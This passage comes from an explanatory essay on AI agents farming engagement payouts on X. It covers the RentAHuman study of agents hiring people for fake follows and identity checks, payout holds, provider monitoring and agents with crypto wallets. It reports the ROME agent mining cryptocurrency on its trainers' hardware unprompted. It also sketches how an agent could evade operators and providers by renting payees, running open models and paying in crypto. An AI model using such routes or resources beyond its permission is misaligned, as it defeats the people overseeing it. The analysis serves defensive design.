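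Chan and colleagues recognised that monitoring agents could also compromise their users' privacy. If an assistant used the same identifier everywhere, websites could build a record of its user's shopping, reading and medical questions. As with personhood credentials, using a different identifier on each site would reduce this problem, but it would make it harder for websites to learn that an agent had misbehaved elsewhere.

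### When agents hire people

Neither kind of identification would stop an agent from paying real people to act for it. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for tasks. They downloaded the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site launched.

Programs posted 99 of the tasks, or 32.7 per cent. Of these, 52 came through the site's API and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets language models use outside software. People can use both routes too, so this doesn't prove that an agent decided to post the tasks. Some accounts posted fast enough to suggest automation. One posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

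Five tasks involved manipulating social media, and three of those came from an account connected through MCP. They asked people to follow accounts or leave comments. One offered $1 each to up to 500 people. Those followers would be real people with their own devices and histories, so a detector that looks for machine-like behaviour would find little to flag, and they would also pass a proof-of-personhood check.

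An operator could in principle buy 500 real followers for $500. Those followers would probably not get the account into X's payout scheme, because few people who follow accounts for a dollar are likely to pay for the verification badge that X requires followers to have.

The study shows that someone offered this work, but gives little evidence of how many people did it. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 tasks were at least partly filled, but their table lists 168 as still open. The 295 probably refers to filled places out of the 12,049 on offer, which would be about 2 per cent. Another table gives the share as 0.8 per cent. The text reports 50,953 applications in total, but that table reports 29,953. On any of these figures, applications far outnumbered filled places.

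One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application. Applicants could do the work before the site treated them as hired, so the requester got a genuine follow without paying. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect this was common, since 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no filled places. But some requesters may have closed tasks they no longer needed, and one unpaid follow isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

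RentAHuman also did not tell workers whether a task had arrived through the website, the API or MCP, although its servers recorded this. The field meant to identify the type of requester was set to "human" for every task posted by a program. Showing workers the route would have been easy, and would have warned them that there might be nobody reading their messages.

The site could also have screened the tasks themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging tasks that offered a large number of places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 tasks, including all five social media tasks, and the researchers considered one of the 52 harmless. They wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The counts also don't match, because the rules caught 51 abusive tasks by the study's count, but its six categories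 of abuse contain only 35.

### Checking who gets paid

Somebody has to collect an account's earnings, however the account gets its followers. X's identity check gives investigators a name to compare with bank records and devices, but the name may be stolen, as X alleged in the Texas case.

People also buy and sell accounts that already earn money, which weakens the check further. The seller may have passed it honestly, and the buyer gets an account that is already approved. X could repeat the identity check whenever an account changes its payout details, and compare the new payee's devices with the old one's. This would inconvenience creators who change banks, but that happens rarely. A buyer could avoid the second check by leaving the seller's payout details in place, but would then have to trust the seller to pass on the money.

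Delaying payments would help even if X never learned who controlled an account. Suppose a farmed account earns $30 a fortnight and X suspends it in week seven. The operator would have received $90 if X paid at the end of each fortnight, but nothing if X held each payment for eight weeks. With the same delay, the operator of an account suspended after 20 weeks would lose the last four payments, or $120 of the $300 earned.

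Honest creators would get all their money, but they would wait ten weeks for the first payment, which could be a serious problem for anyone who relies on the income. X could shorten the delay for creators with a long record, though their accounts would then sell for more.

Clawback, or recovering money after paying it, avoids delaying payments to honest creators, but works only while the platform can still reach the money. X can easily deduct an overpayment from an account's next payout. Once an operator has abandoned the account and moved the money through several banks, X has to sue, which the London claim shows is expensive. X can also pay creators through X Money, its own payment service. That might make recovery easier because X could see a transfer before the money left its system, but operators would presumably empty their accounts quickly.

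### What model providers can see

Only the model's provider can see the operator's instructions. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. It ran more than 100 invented personas on X and Facebook, and used Anthropic's Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on a post. The personas would have looked like separate people to X, but Anthropic could see that one customer was directing all of them.

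The clients wanted to influence politics, so this was not a farm for engagement payouts. But an operator who used Claude to manage 100 paid accounts would reveal much the same pattern. An operator who only asked for "a friendly reply that ends with a question" would be far harder to notice, because a company answering its customers might send the same request thousands of times a day. The provider would not know whether X had paid for the replies, or even whether anyone had posted them.

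X has the payment information that model providers lack, and combining it with the providers' records would make farms easier to find. But it would also give X access to what people ask a chatbot, including honest creators who use one to improve their grammar. A narrower arrangement would let X ask a provider about a particular account only after finding other evidence of fraud.

A more basic limit of provider monitoring is that an operator can download an open model and run it privately. Replying to strangers doesn't take a very capable model, so closing an operator's account may interrupt the operation only briefly. Providers can do more against operations that depend on the strongest models, for instance to plan a campaign or adapt to X's countermeasures.

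### Agents with their own wallets

All of these controls depend on an agent's earnings eventually reaching an operator. But an agent can hold money itself, because a program can create a crypto wallet, which is just a pair of cryptographic keys, without giving a name. The agent could then use its earnings to pay for computing power and keep working without anyone's help.

Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, is the best-known early case. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after they exchanged posts. Later that year someone created a token called GOAT, inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, and gave the model some of the tokens. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT to its followers, and for a time its holdings were worth millions of dollars.

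Truth Terminal's posts attracted a great deal of money, but it came from a gift and from speculation in a token that later lost most of its value. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, screened its posts and looked after its wallet, so X or a court could hold him responsible.

Another case involved less human direction. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers connected with Alibaba reported that ROME, an agent they were training, had used their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. They discovered this when a firewall flagged unusual traffic from their servers. Other people paid for the hardware, so the episode is weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself. It does show the value of monitoring the computers an agent runs on, since the firewall's alert did not depend on anything the agent wrote.

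Neither case is evidence of sustained earnings. Over several months, an agent would have to take in more than it spent on models, servers and fees, and the money would have to come from people with no interest in the experiment. Gifts would not count, nor would gains on a token that is famous because the agent owns it. The agent's logs would also have to show that it chose the source of income itself.

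RentAHuman provides some evidence of agents offering to spend money. An account connected through MCP offered $90 for a robot body design, in a post written as if by the agent ("I need a body"). Mehta and Deshkumar think the post's technical detail and the account's rapid posting are consistent with an agent having written it, but they could not rule out that a person did.

An agent that could hire people might get past some of the checks on payees. It cannot pass X's identity check itself, but it could pay someone to do so. One task on RentAHuman offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company, and others offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who registered with an exchange and proved their identity. Workers saw only the task description, so someone who passed an identity check for an agent might not learn that they were working for one, or what it planned to do.

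If such an agent rented a payee, ran on an open model and paid for its server in cryptocurrency, it would have no operator to sue and no model provider monitoring its instructions. The server company could still cut the agent off, but probably wouldn't know what it was doing. X could use only controls that work no matter who runs an account, such as suspending it, limiting each payee to one account, or holding its earnings. If X suspended the account during an eight-week hold, the agent would lose its earnings and the $150 it had paid for the payee's name.
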